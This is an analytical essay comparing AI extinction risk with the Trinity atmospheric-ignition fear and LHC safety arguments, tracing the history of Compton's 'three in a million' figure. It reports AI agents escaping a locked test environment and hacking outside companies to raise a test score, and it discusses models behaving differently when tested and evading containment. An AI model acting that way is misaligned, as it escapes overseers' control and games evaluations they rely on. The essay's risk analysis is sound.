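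However, most of these physicists thought they had ruled the disaster out, not that they were accepting a small risk. When Kent put the question to Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe replied that the calculation was definitive and left nothing to attach a probability to, because no bomb could plausibly create the conditions that ignition requires. Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks about their bounds on the risk from RHIC, but still held that the theoretical arguments were compelling enough without them. Dar and colleagues considered the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

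The physicists left the possibility of catastrophe open only in the sense that any argument might contain a mistake. Someone who checks that the gas is off before leaving the house might also be mistaken, but they have not accepted a 10% chance of an explosion.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar point by comparing AI to a bridge, in comments that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he says, somebody would close it immediately.

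Compton may be an exception, a physicist who knowingly accepted some risk of ending the world. If Buck's account is accurate, which is open to doubt, Compton believed the chance was slightly under three in a million and let the work continue. Kent infers that Compton meant the figure seriously. This would show that the acceptable risk can be above zero, but it doesn't help a developer who thinks the risk from AI is thousands of times higher.

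A developer who admits the danger is real might do better to cite another experiment from the same project. In 1942, physicists in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor. They knew the chain reaction they intended to start could run away, but they went ahead because they had control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In a comment quoted by Deseret News, Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind compares this experiment to AI and concludes that we need control rods for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development.

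AI developers can say that they are proceeding in much the same way, releasing one model at a time and watching what happens. But an accident with the Chicago reactor would have been a disaster for Chicago rather than for humanity. The physicists could also pull a rod out a little, count the neutrons and compare the result with their predictions, and the reactor would not behave differently because they were measuring it. In another of the comments that akrolsmir copied, Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, says we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

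### Two false alarms

The atomic bomb did not ignite the air, and particle colliders have run for years without harming the planet. Serious people investigated both frightening and unprecedented possibilities, and both fears proved unfounded. Someone who has heard two such alarms might reasonably have less patience with the next one, especially when nobody can support it with a calculation.

Two cases justify only a small discount, though. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for when we start with no idea how often something happens. If it has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). After two false alarms, the chance that the next alarm is true is 1 in 4. It would take eight false alarms in a row to bring the chance down to Hinton's 10%, and about 333,000 to reach Compton's limit. The rule assumes that all the alarms are of the same kind and that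 we know nothing else about them, so 1 in 4 is not a sound estimate of the risk from AI, but the calculation does show that two false alarms are weak evidence about the next one.

The list of precedents is also biased, because nobody would be left to add an experiment that had destroyed the world. Suppose that half of all such alarms were true and that scientists went ahead every time. One world in four would survive two experiments, and its inhabitants would have seen only false alarms.

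This objection has limits. Surviving two experiments is less likely if they are dangerous, so survival may be some evidence of safety, just as someone who survives several rounds of Russian roulette has some reason to suspect that the gun was empty. Philosophers disagree about whether we may count our own survival as evidence, given that we could not have observed the alternative. People can also survive a true alarm by heeding it. If Bethe's calculation had shown that the test would ignite the atmosphere, the physicists would presumably have called it off, and we would now count ignition as a true alarm.

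The result also depends on which alarms one counts. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in heavy atoms would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. According to Tallarita, Soddy did not think this was likely. No such weapon has destroyed the Earth, but Soddy was right about the energy, and the Trinity test released some of it in 1945.

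Bomb designers have also made mistakes in the dangerous direction. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little, and it contributed a great deal. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation, and the number it killed is still disputed. A reader of LA-602 would worry about the same kind of mistake, an overlooked reaction. But the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger, which left room for some mistakes.

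We don't have to rely on a count of false alarms, because we know why these two were false. Hot air loses energy as X-rays faster than nitrogen fusion can replace it, and cosmic rays have been causing collisions like those in the colliders for billions of years without disaster. Neither fact has any bearing on AI. To dismiss the alarm about AI as confidently, we would need a comparable reason why AI cannot cause the disaster.

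The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. This is the right kind of argument, because if it is correct, it removes the main fear regardless of what happened at Los Alamos. But atmospheric ignition looked less likely the more physicists calculated and measured, and the evidence on AI has not developed that way. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This is a long way from human extinction, but it makes alarm about AI harder to dismiss.

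### The fear that a rival will get there first

The physicists who built the bomb had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to their views on ignition. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the US to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did. According to Michael Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, they reasoned that winning the race would win the war sooner and save lives.

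In Britain the following year, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued in a memorandum, which Tallarita quotes, that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they thought Germany might well be developing one, and no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the most effective reply was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, realized in the spring of 1941 that some country would inevitably build the bomb. He began taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he told an interviewer that he had never stopped.

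The argument was strong at the time because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been appalling. Nautilus reports that even after discussing the possibility of ignition, Compton and Oppenheimer decided they had no option but to press ahead.

Many people now make the same argument about China. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing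 down on their own would give the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up.

This argument holds that a rival's victory would be terrible even if the technology worked as its builders intended. It also holds that the rival would run the same risk of destroying the world, so stopping would save nobody.

Compton told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. That answers the claim about a rival's victory, because people may one day overthrow a tyranny but cannot recover from extinction. The remark was easier to make in 1959, long after the Nazis' defeat, than it would have been in 1942, and "slavery" understates what they had planned for millions of people. Someone might therefore accept a somewhat larger risk than Compton would, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify a risk of 10%.

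The decision to press ahead was consistent with the remark, because Compton and Oppenheimer could continue to design the bomb while Bethe and others studied ignition, and could still refuse to set it off. AI developers find it harder to separate building from testing because, as Häggström points out, they have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe.

Compton was also thinking about a different danger from the one Frisch and Peierls addressed in the British memorandum. They wanted a weapon that would deter Germany, which made sense because its owner could decide when to use it. Ignition would have killed both sides whoever caused it, so getting there first would have been no advantage. Had Bethe found that the air would burn, the sensible course might even have been to tell the Germans. Similarly, a government that expects to control its AI has a reason to want it before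 China does. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control and killing everyone, including its own citizens, that reason is much weaker.

The remaining claim is that the rival would go ahead anyway. Suppose an American company would run a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a more careless Chinese company would run a 12% risk. If the American company stops, the remaining risk is 12% multiplied by the chance that the Chinese company carries on and succeeds. Stopping makes extinction less likely unless that chance is above about 83%. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how sure one is that the rival would carry on and succeed.

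The physicists were far too sure about Germany, whose leadership had decided against a full-scale bomb program by June 1942. German physicists expected a bomb to take years, and the army needed the materials and workers for other things. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. A version of the ignition fear therefore reached the German leadership too, though the time and resources required probably mattered more.

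An AI scientist writes in Scientific American that the German bomb effort stopped in 1944, but that date is closer to when the Allies discovered how small the effort was. The writer also points out that Los Alamos carried on even after Germany surrendered, and that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when the Nazi threat had ended. The Trinity test took place ten weeks after the surrender. The US was still fighting Japan, but the danger of a German bomb could no longer justify the test.

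It would be unfair to blame the scientists for misjudging a secret program in an enemy country. American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles and later found only a handful. They had also underestimated the Soviet atomic program, which tested its first bomb in 1949, years earlier than many of them expected.

China is a different sort of rival from wartime Germany, because it plainly has a serious AI industry, and anyone can download some of its best models. Nobody knows whether China would keep racing toward superintelligence if American companies slowed down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asks, "Why would China wait?" The answer may depend on what the US does, because a country that races out of fear of a rival gives that rival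 a reason to race too. Scientific American's opinion piece *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that the US itself "fired the starting gun" in the nuclear arms race.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the AI companies addressed this problem directly in *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. (Deseret News wrongly describes this as a request to slow development until humans can ensure control.)

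The list that akrolsmir copied on 28 July 2026, the day of publication, had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. It included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total soon reached 1,376. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one rough count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories still made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees and 3.3% of OpenAI's.

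Alex Zhao's warning about an arms race with China comes from this list. Zhao thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily, but that the risks taken in a race with China might lead to anything from the destruction of key infrastructure to the "general disempowerment of humanity". Zhao's history is shaky, but the comment doesn't defend going ahead. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, comes closer to defending it. Moore supported developing the tools and wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

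Sam Altman also favors some kind of pacing. Axios, which calls him a leading proponent of accelerating AI, reports that he has discussed the need for it with White House officials and that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the statement. He also said that the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The Next Web quotes a complaint from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI did stop, at least for a while, but a brief pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race, so it doesn't show that a company could sustain a pause lasting years.

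Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. That description may be wrong if the signatories are right about the danger. A company whose leaders believe that racing could kill them along with everyone else might prefer to slow down if the others did too, but it would need confidence that they would. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argues in his comment on the statement that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various companies can all see that the others also want to slow down.

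Tallarita is less hopeful. He thinks someone is extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons that led scientists to build the bomb. One is national prestige, since nuclear weapons became a mark of power, and other states resented being told to do without them. Another is disbelief. Tallarita read a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered friends about them for years, yet he admits that the possibility of everyone dying has not meaningfully affected his own life choices.

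These reasons explain why people go ahead, but they do not justify it. The belief that the technology is inevitable looks more like a justification, because it seems to make each builder's choice irrelevant. Tallarita notes that if the bomb or superintelligence is bound to come, there is no point in asking whether anyone should build it. But Rotblat could still decide not to work on the bomb, even though the others finished it. The date was not inevitable either, since the bomb would probably have arrived years later without a wartime crash program. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the option of more time.

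## The argument that the cases are too different to compare

The precedents can be used to criticize or defend frontier AI only if AI resembles a bomb test or a collider in the ways that matter. Many critics think it doesn't, and between them they point to about half a dozen differences, often as reasons to drop the comparison. But a difference can also make one case look worse than the other. If the physicists had grounds for confidence that AI developers lack, the cases do differ, but in a way that offers no reassurance about AI.

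### Nuclear analogies in general

Critics of nuclear analogies mostly object to something broader than the comparison with atmospheric ignition. Gibbons observes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have become the dominant one. She thinks it is misdirecting policy. She considers three parts of it neglected: who has the authority to use the technology, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the Manhattan Project as a model for developing AI.

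Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on the question of authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, while a released model does harm "downstream", for example when people use it to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

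This is a good objection to copying AI policy from arms control, but it mostly doesn't apply to the ignition precedent, which concerned an accident that setting off the bomb might have caused, whoever owned it. The matching fear about AI is that developers lose control of a system, perhaps before they release it. If the fear is instead that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, neither the ignition precedent nor the collider one is much help.

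### A theory of hot air and no theory of AI

The physicists who worried about ignition knew most of the relevant laws. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume a deliberately high value and still find that the air would cool.

The same worst-case method fails for AI. If we assume that a future system is as capable and as hostile as possible, we will always predict disaster. No known law limits capability or hostility, so we can't learn anything about the likely case from the worst one. Developers can predict fairly well how much more computing power in training will improve a model's text prediction, but they can't predict from this what the model will be able to do, still less what it will try to do.

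Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that even the thing to calculate is unclear. One standard formula is

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. For extinction, the exposure is enormous, because it includes every human life from some date in the next decade until the Sun burns out. But the hazard is just "AI", a word Benthall considers too imprecise for a discussion of extinction. Teller's hazard was the fusion of nitrogen nuclei in air heated by a bomb, so Bethe knew what to calculate. The AI hazard can be described more precisely too, for instance as a system that acquires computing power without permission and resists attempts to switch it off. But nobody has a formula for the chance that a particular training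 run will produce such a system.

The lack of a theory isn't evidence of danger, and the philosopher Robert Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, gives a reason to ignore some warnings that have no theory behind them. Crease was answering Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter who had argued that the LHC might destroy the world through dangers nobody had thought of. He distinguishes two kinds of probability. Established probabilities come from sound principles and records of how often things happen, as with coin tosses and human mortality. "Fictive or subjective" ones come from assumptions that nobody has been able to check, and Crease thinks it would be folly to act on them. He says that someone could surely invent a theory in which poetry drives people to mass murder, but that this would be no reason to ban poets.

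Hubinger's 10% is fictive by this standard. So is any reassuringly small number for AI, and so was any probability Teller might have given for ignition in 1942. Compton thought Teller's question needed more study despite the lack of data. Crease would presumably approve, because he also says that investigating the world is far safer than not investigating it. His distinction is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but not a reason to think the true figure is low.

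Alex Zhao's comparison between Trinity and an AI arms race also fails because the physicists had a theory. They used it to work through the danger before the test, so they were not reckless, whether or not the AI companies are. The physicists are a better example of the caution that Zhao wants, though to follow it, AI developers would first need to find something they could calculate.

### No cosmic rays for superintelligence

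The LHC would have looked safe even to someone who distrusted the theories of high-energy physics. In *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) argues that the machine is safe because it does nothing the universe hasn't already done many times. He adds that this doesn't depend on any "arrogant presumption" that physicists understand what happens at high energies. Cosmic rays have already caused such collisions, and the white dwarfs and neutron stars they hit are still there.

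Nobody has a record like this for superintelligence. The closest precedent may be our own species, which became much better than the other apes at planning and making tools. Their survival now depends largely on what we do. But this is a single case, and the other apes didn't design us or test us first.

The cosmic-ray argument works because physicists know roughly how many collisions have taken place. A similar argument about AI would start from the fact that astronomers haven't seen superintelligent machines spreading from star to star, which they might have noticed if other civilizations had built them. But we have no idea how many civilizations have built such a machine, and if none has, we can't learn anything from their absence about what would happen if we did.

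If cosmic rays had never reached LHC energies, the collider would have been just as safe, but physicists would have had to rely on theory, as Bethe did in 1942. Bethe could rely on theory because the theory was good. AI developers have neither a good theory nor a natural record like the one cosmic rays provide. The lack of a record removes one way of finding out that the danger from AI is small, but it doesn't make AI itself more dangerous.

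Carroll separately answers the objection that nobody can be perfectly sure the LHC is safe. You can't be perfectly sure that opening a jar of tomato sauce won't release a mutant virus that kills everyone within two weeks, he says, but it would be absurd to leave the jar closed for that reason. The comparison works well for the LHC but less well for AI, because people have safely opened billions of jars and have no such record with advanced AI, and because some AI developers put the chance of it ending the world at 10%.

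### Precautions against something that can respond

An AI system might behave differently because people are testing it, or find a way around their attempts to contain it, whereas hot air radiates at the same rate whether or not anyone has calculated it. Euan Lawson, editor of the *British Journal of General Practice*, draws this contrast when he writes that nuclear weapons "were not smarter than us" in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

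Even publishing a test of an AI model can make the test less useful, because developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include descriptions of tests used on earlier models. The atmospheric-ignition case did not have this problem, since publishing research on nitrogen does not change how it fuses.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment, which the company disclosed in July 2026, is a disputed example of a system defeating precautions. The agents reached places including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to reports that the model had "gone rogue". He passes on a more mundane account from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which the engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent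 hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. By her account, they could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball thinks the usual way of telling the story relieves the company of responsibility.

On Mitchell's account, the incident was a fairly ordinary security failure. Even so, it couldn't have happened with air. A gas will leak through a gap that an engineer overlooks, but it won't then break into another company's computers to get a better test score. The engineers' ability to switch the system off was also of little use while they weren't watching it.

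The ability to respond can also make AI safer. Unlike nitrogen, a model can be trained to follow instructions, admit mistakes and monitor other models for signs of trouble. But developers have to know whether the training has worked, and that would be hard to tell if the model behaved well only during tests. On balance, then, the ability to respond makes AI look more dangerous where the fear is that developers will lose control.

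This difference matters even to people who don't expect an AI to outwit anyone. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it will confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily, and not the possibility that it escapes control. People who want to misuse that power will also respond to precautions. If one company's model refuses to help them, they can look for a way around the refusal or try another company's model.

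### One test or a series of systems

If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody could have tried again. AI developers build a series of systems, and they can test each one, fix the problems they find and apply what they learn to the next. Of the differences between the cases, this one most obviously favors AI.

*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford center for international security, also rejects the all-or-nothing picture. It compares AI to a nuclear winter rather than to thermonuclear war itself. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and cause further harm that is hard to predict. On this view, AI is already disrupting society through disinformation, political polarization and mass-produced fake media. Gradual harm gives people time to notice it, but a nuclear winter is an odd model for a danger that people can correct as they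 go along, because nobody could remove the smoke from the sky.

Developing a series of AI systems reduces the risk more if more of the dangerous flaws show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 10% if developers learned nothing from earlier systems. If they caught nine dangerous flaws out of ten in time, the risk would fall to about 1%. To reduce it to Compton's three in a million, they would have to catch all but one in 33,000. They are most likely to miss the flaws that appear only in systems capable of hiding them.

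The bomb and the LHC also belonged to a series. Bombs grew far larger after Trinity, and CERN raised the LHC's collision energy in steps over more than a decade. The original safety arguments still applied at each step, because LA-602 covered every temperature and the cosmic-ray record extends well beyond LHC energies. Tests of an AI model, by contrast, are mainly evidence about that model, so when developers train a more capable one, they have to test again and can't be sure that the old results still apply. Developers have more chances to learn from a series of AI systems than the physicists had from theirs, but they could also be wrong more often.

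### Risks that depend on what people do

The physicists at Los Alamos were uncertain about a fact of nature. If Bethe was right that ignition was impossible, no carelessness on their part could have caused it. The risk from AI depends partly on what companies and governments do over the next few years, so any estimate of it has to include a guess about how people will behave, and perhaps about how they will react to the estimate.

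This gives people a chance to reduce the risk, since a warning about AI can change what developers do. They never had that chance with ignition, because no warning could have affected whether nitrogen would fuse. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends that policymakers focus on norms for responsible behavior rather than try to lock down AI development. It also suggests that hostile countries could share safety technology, much as Americans and Soviets shared expertise in restricting access to nuclear weapons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before attempts at international agreements.

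Safety that depends on good choices is less secure than safety that comes from physics. Nuclear bombs couldn't ignite the air, even if their designers had never considered the danger. With AI, one careful company doesn't protect the world from a careless one. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%.

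Nuclear war is a better comparison for AI risk than atmospheric ignition in one respect, because physics doesn't fix its probability either. A new president or a faulty warning system can change it. Gibbons's concern about how much depends on single individuals applies directly to nuclear war.

### Who is alarmed

Many of the best-known opponents of the LHC came from outside particle physics, such as Reynosa and the chemist Otto Rössler. Carroll dismissed the collider's critics as an "alarmist brigade, desperate for continued relevance". In AI, some of the most alarmed people build the systems. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023.

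This difference makes AI look much more dangerous than the LHC if specialists are the best judges, but Ball denies that they are. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. To him, Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon brought up the OpenAI incident, and Ball wanted the interviewer to ask whether that was all Coxon had. Ball is just as skeptical of optimists. He says a forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade leaves people who actually develop drugs staring into the distance.

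Three weeks later, Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the industry for the whole story of extinction. He argues that technology companies exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and a public culture poorly equipped to criticize what technologists say. In his account, the companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and they now seem to believe it themselves. According to this myth, AI is dangerous because it is a work of genius, and it is coming whether we like it or not. Ball says the real counterargument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

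Ball would therefore object to dividing 10% by Compton's limit even if both numbers were sound, because doing so keeps the discussion on the industry's chosen subject. He would rather discuss fraud, child sexual abuse images, stolen artistic work and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who has pointed out that talk of existential threats may obscure these dangers, intentionally or not.

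Ball is right that people who build a technology aren't necessarily good at predicting what it will do to the world. Particle physicists had studied the processes that could have made a black hole dangerous, but nobody, including the engineers who train language models, has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. Alarm inside AI companies may also partly reflect who chose to work there. Benthall notes that fears of extinction helped motivate many of the founders, and those founders probably attracted employees who shared their fears.

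His claim that the industry imposed the story is less convincing. The earlier warnings he lists came from people who weren't selling AI models: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Soares and Yudkowsky, whose institute wants the companies to stop. People in the industry also disagree about the story. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

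Ignoring the insiders completely would remove one reason for alarm without giving us a reason for confidence. Physicists didn't have to ask the public to trust their credentials over Rössler's, because they could point to cosmic rays, and an outsider could follow the argument. Ball offers no comparable argument for AI.

The ignition case doesn't fit the contrast between insiders and outsiders. Teller, who raised the alarm, was a leading expert on the subject, and the insiders became less worried because they did the calculations.

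### Whether the differences make AI worse

People who fear AI can accept nearly all of these differences and use them to support their own argument. They say that AI researchers, unlike the physicists, can't settle their question. Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. Max Tegmark attempted a calculation like the one before Trinity and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

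This reply is right about the evidence. The differences that favor AI are the chances to correct mistakes and make better choices, which help only if people take them. The physicists' reassurance didn't depend on anyone's good behavior. A developer who calls the cases too different to compare also can't take comfort from the fact that the air didn't burn and the LHC didn't destroy the Earth.

An open question can still have a harmless answer. In 1900, before anyone had discovered the atomic nucleus, no physicist could have proved that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the air, but the air was no more likely to ignite then than it is now. How much an open question should worry us depends on how good the reasons were for asking it. Ball and Cal Newport think the reasons for fearing superintelligence are poor, so they can agree that nobody has ruled out a disaster without worrying about one.

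People who think there are good reasons to worry about AI can argue that its current state should be compared to 1942, when Teller had just raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, rather than to the morning of the Trinity test. But even in 1942, physicists knew they had to compare the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose, whereas AI researchers haven't agreed on what to measure.

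## Where the small historical probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

The best-known number from the atmospheric-ignition episode, "three in a million," goes back to Pearl Buck's article in the 8 March 1959 issue of American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. It did not come from comparing the two energies that physicists in 1942 knew they had to compare. People now cite it alongside estimates of the risk from AI, usually as though somebody had calculated it.

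### What Buck reported

More than sixteen years had passed since Oppenheimer told Compton that a bomb might ignite the air. Buck directly quoted much of what Compton told her, including the remark about Nazi slavery, but gave the probability in her own words. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

Three in a million was the probability at which Compton would have stopped, not the calculated probability, which Buck described only as "slightly less".

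The claim that the calculated odds were "slightly less" than Compton's limit is the hardest part to believe. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, which can't be turned into a probability in any obvious way. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. It would also be quite a coincidence for the odds of something so unfamiliar to fall just below a limit Compton had already chosen. More likely, Compton or Buck later attached a number to a risk that Compton remembered as tiny.

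The physics in Buck's article is also unreliable. In it, Compton explains that hydrogen nuclei are "unstable", but an ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, which is about as stable as anything known. Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, would have known this, so either he simplified heavily for a novelist or Buck garbled what he said.

Kent nevertheless thinks Buck got the main point right. If Buck had misunderstood, Compton could easily have corrected the record, and he had every reason to, because the article made him look like someone who had gambled with the future of humanity. Illness doesn't seem to explain his silence, since he was still lecturing the month before he died in 1962, according to Stewart's essay for AI Impacts. But Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton may have had less reason to respond.

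Readers in 1959 could not check the number against LA-602, which remained secret until February 1973. They could have read Bethe's March 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which explained why air and water would not explode but gave no probability to compare with Buck's.

### How Bethe and Compton could both be right

Bethe denied the figure for the rest of his life, though his explanation of it changed. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In the 1991 interview with Horgan, he said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the danger was "still spooking in his mind". In 2000, through the intermediary who relayed Kent's question, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

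In the last two explanations, Bethe blames Compton rather than Buck, which suggests that he had come to accept that Compton said something of the kind. Bethe always maintained that no calculation had produced the number, and he was better placed than Compton to know. Most likely, Buck reported the limit more or less correctly, and nobody had calculated a figure just below it.

Compton, who would speak of three chances in a million, still disagreed with Bethe, who wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But they may have been answering different questions. Bethe was describing nature, in which a million Trinity bombs would ignite the atmosphere zero times rather than three. Compton may have been describing how sure he was that the physicists were right. Similarly, whether 1,000,003 is prime isn't a matter of chance, but someone who has checked it by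 hand might reasonably be only 99% sure.

What the physicists wrote and said at the time fits this reading. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi in a letter that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. The properties of nitrogen were the same before and after Trinity, so Teller can only have meant that physicists had been less sure about them. (He also wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to play down its risks by comparison.)

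Bethe had earlier been more cautious. Shortly after the war, Time quoted him assuring the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and was playing down the concerns that remained in 1945. James Conant, one of the leaders of the wartime scientific effort, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when the Trinity flash lasted longer than he expected.

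This doesn't fully reconcile the two men. Buck wrote that the figure came from calculation, and a calculation of energy rates cannot measure its own reliability. When Bethe called three in a million far too large, he seemed to mean that he would have been more confident than Compton, not just that Compton had asked the wrong question.

### Errors in the retelling

Compton's number appears in several versions in arguments about AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study of whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, Engels, Baek, Max Tegmark and colleagues (2025) introduce the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence. They call the story behind the name "apocryphal" and give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's. News coverage of the proposed constant in May 2025 gave a different number. According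 to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Compton approved Trinity after putting the chance at slightly less than one in three million. Horgan had made the same mistake in 2015 and repeated it in 2023.

| Version | Figure | How many times larger a 10% risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | 3 in 1,000,000 | about 33,000 |
| Horgan; PC Gamer | 1 in 3,000,000 | about 300,000 |
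| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | about 3,300 |

The highest version of the figure is 90 times the lowest, but a 10% risk is far larger than any of them. The errors therefore don't change the conclusion for anyone who thinks AI is that dangerous, and they show that people making the comparison rarely need the number to be right.

The number was a limit in Buck's article, but PC Gamer's retelling presents it as the result of tests that Compton carried out. If Bethe's memory was accurate, Compton did not do the calculation and had not read it, so it is odd to name a calculation after him.

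Häggström's paper and the comment from Matheny that CSET published both get dates wrong, with opposite effects. Dating LA-602 before Trinity makes the project's leaders seem to have ignored a written request for more work. If the first calculations are placed after Trinity, the physicists seem not to have checked the risk at all before the test.

The story that Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%, which Matheny also repeats, probably grew out of a joke. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a Los Alamos history of the test, describes Fermi jokingly taking bets, hours before the explosion, on whether success would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was displeased at first but later decided the talk had helped "smooth down the frayed nerves" at the base camp. Bethe also remembered the bet as a way to relieve tension and said Fermi didn't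 believe in the danger.

Even a serious bet would tell us little about what Fermi believed, because odds are informative only if somebody expects to be paid. Nobody who bets on the end of the world can collect, so a bettor might as well bet against it at any odds, however likely they think it is.

### What the Moon and the supernovas can rule out

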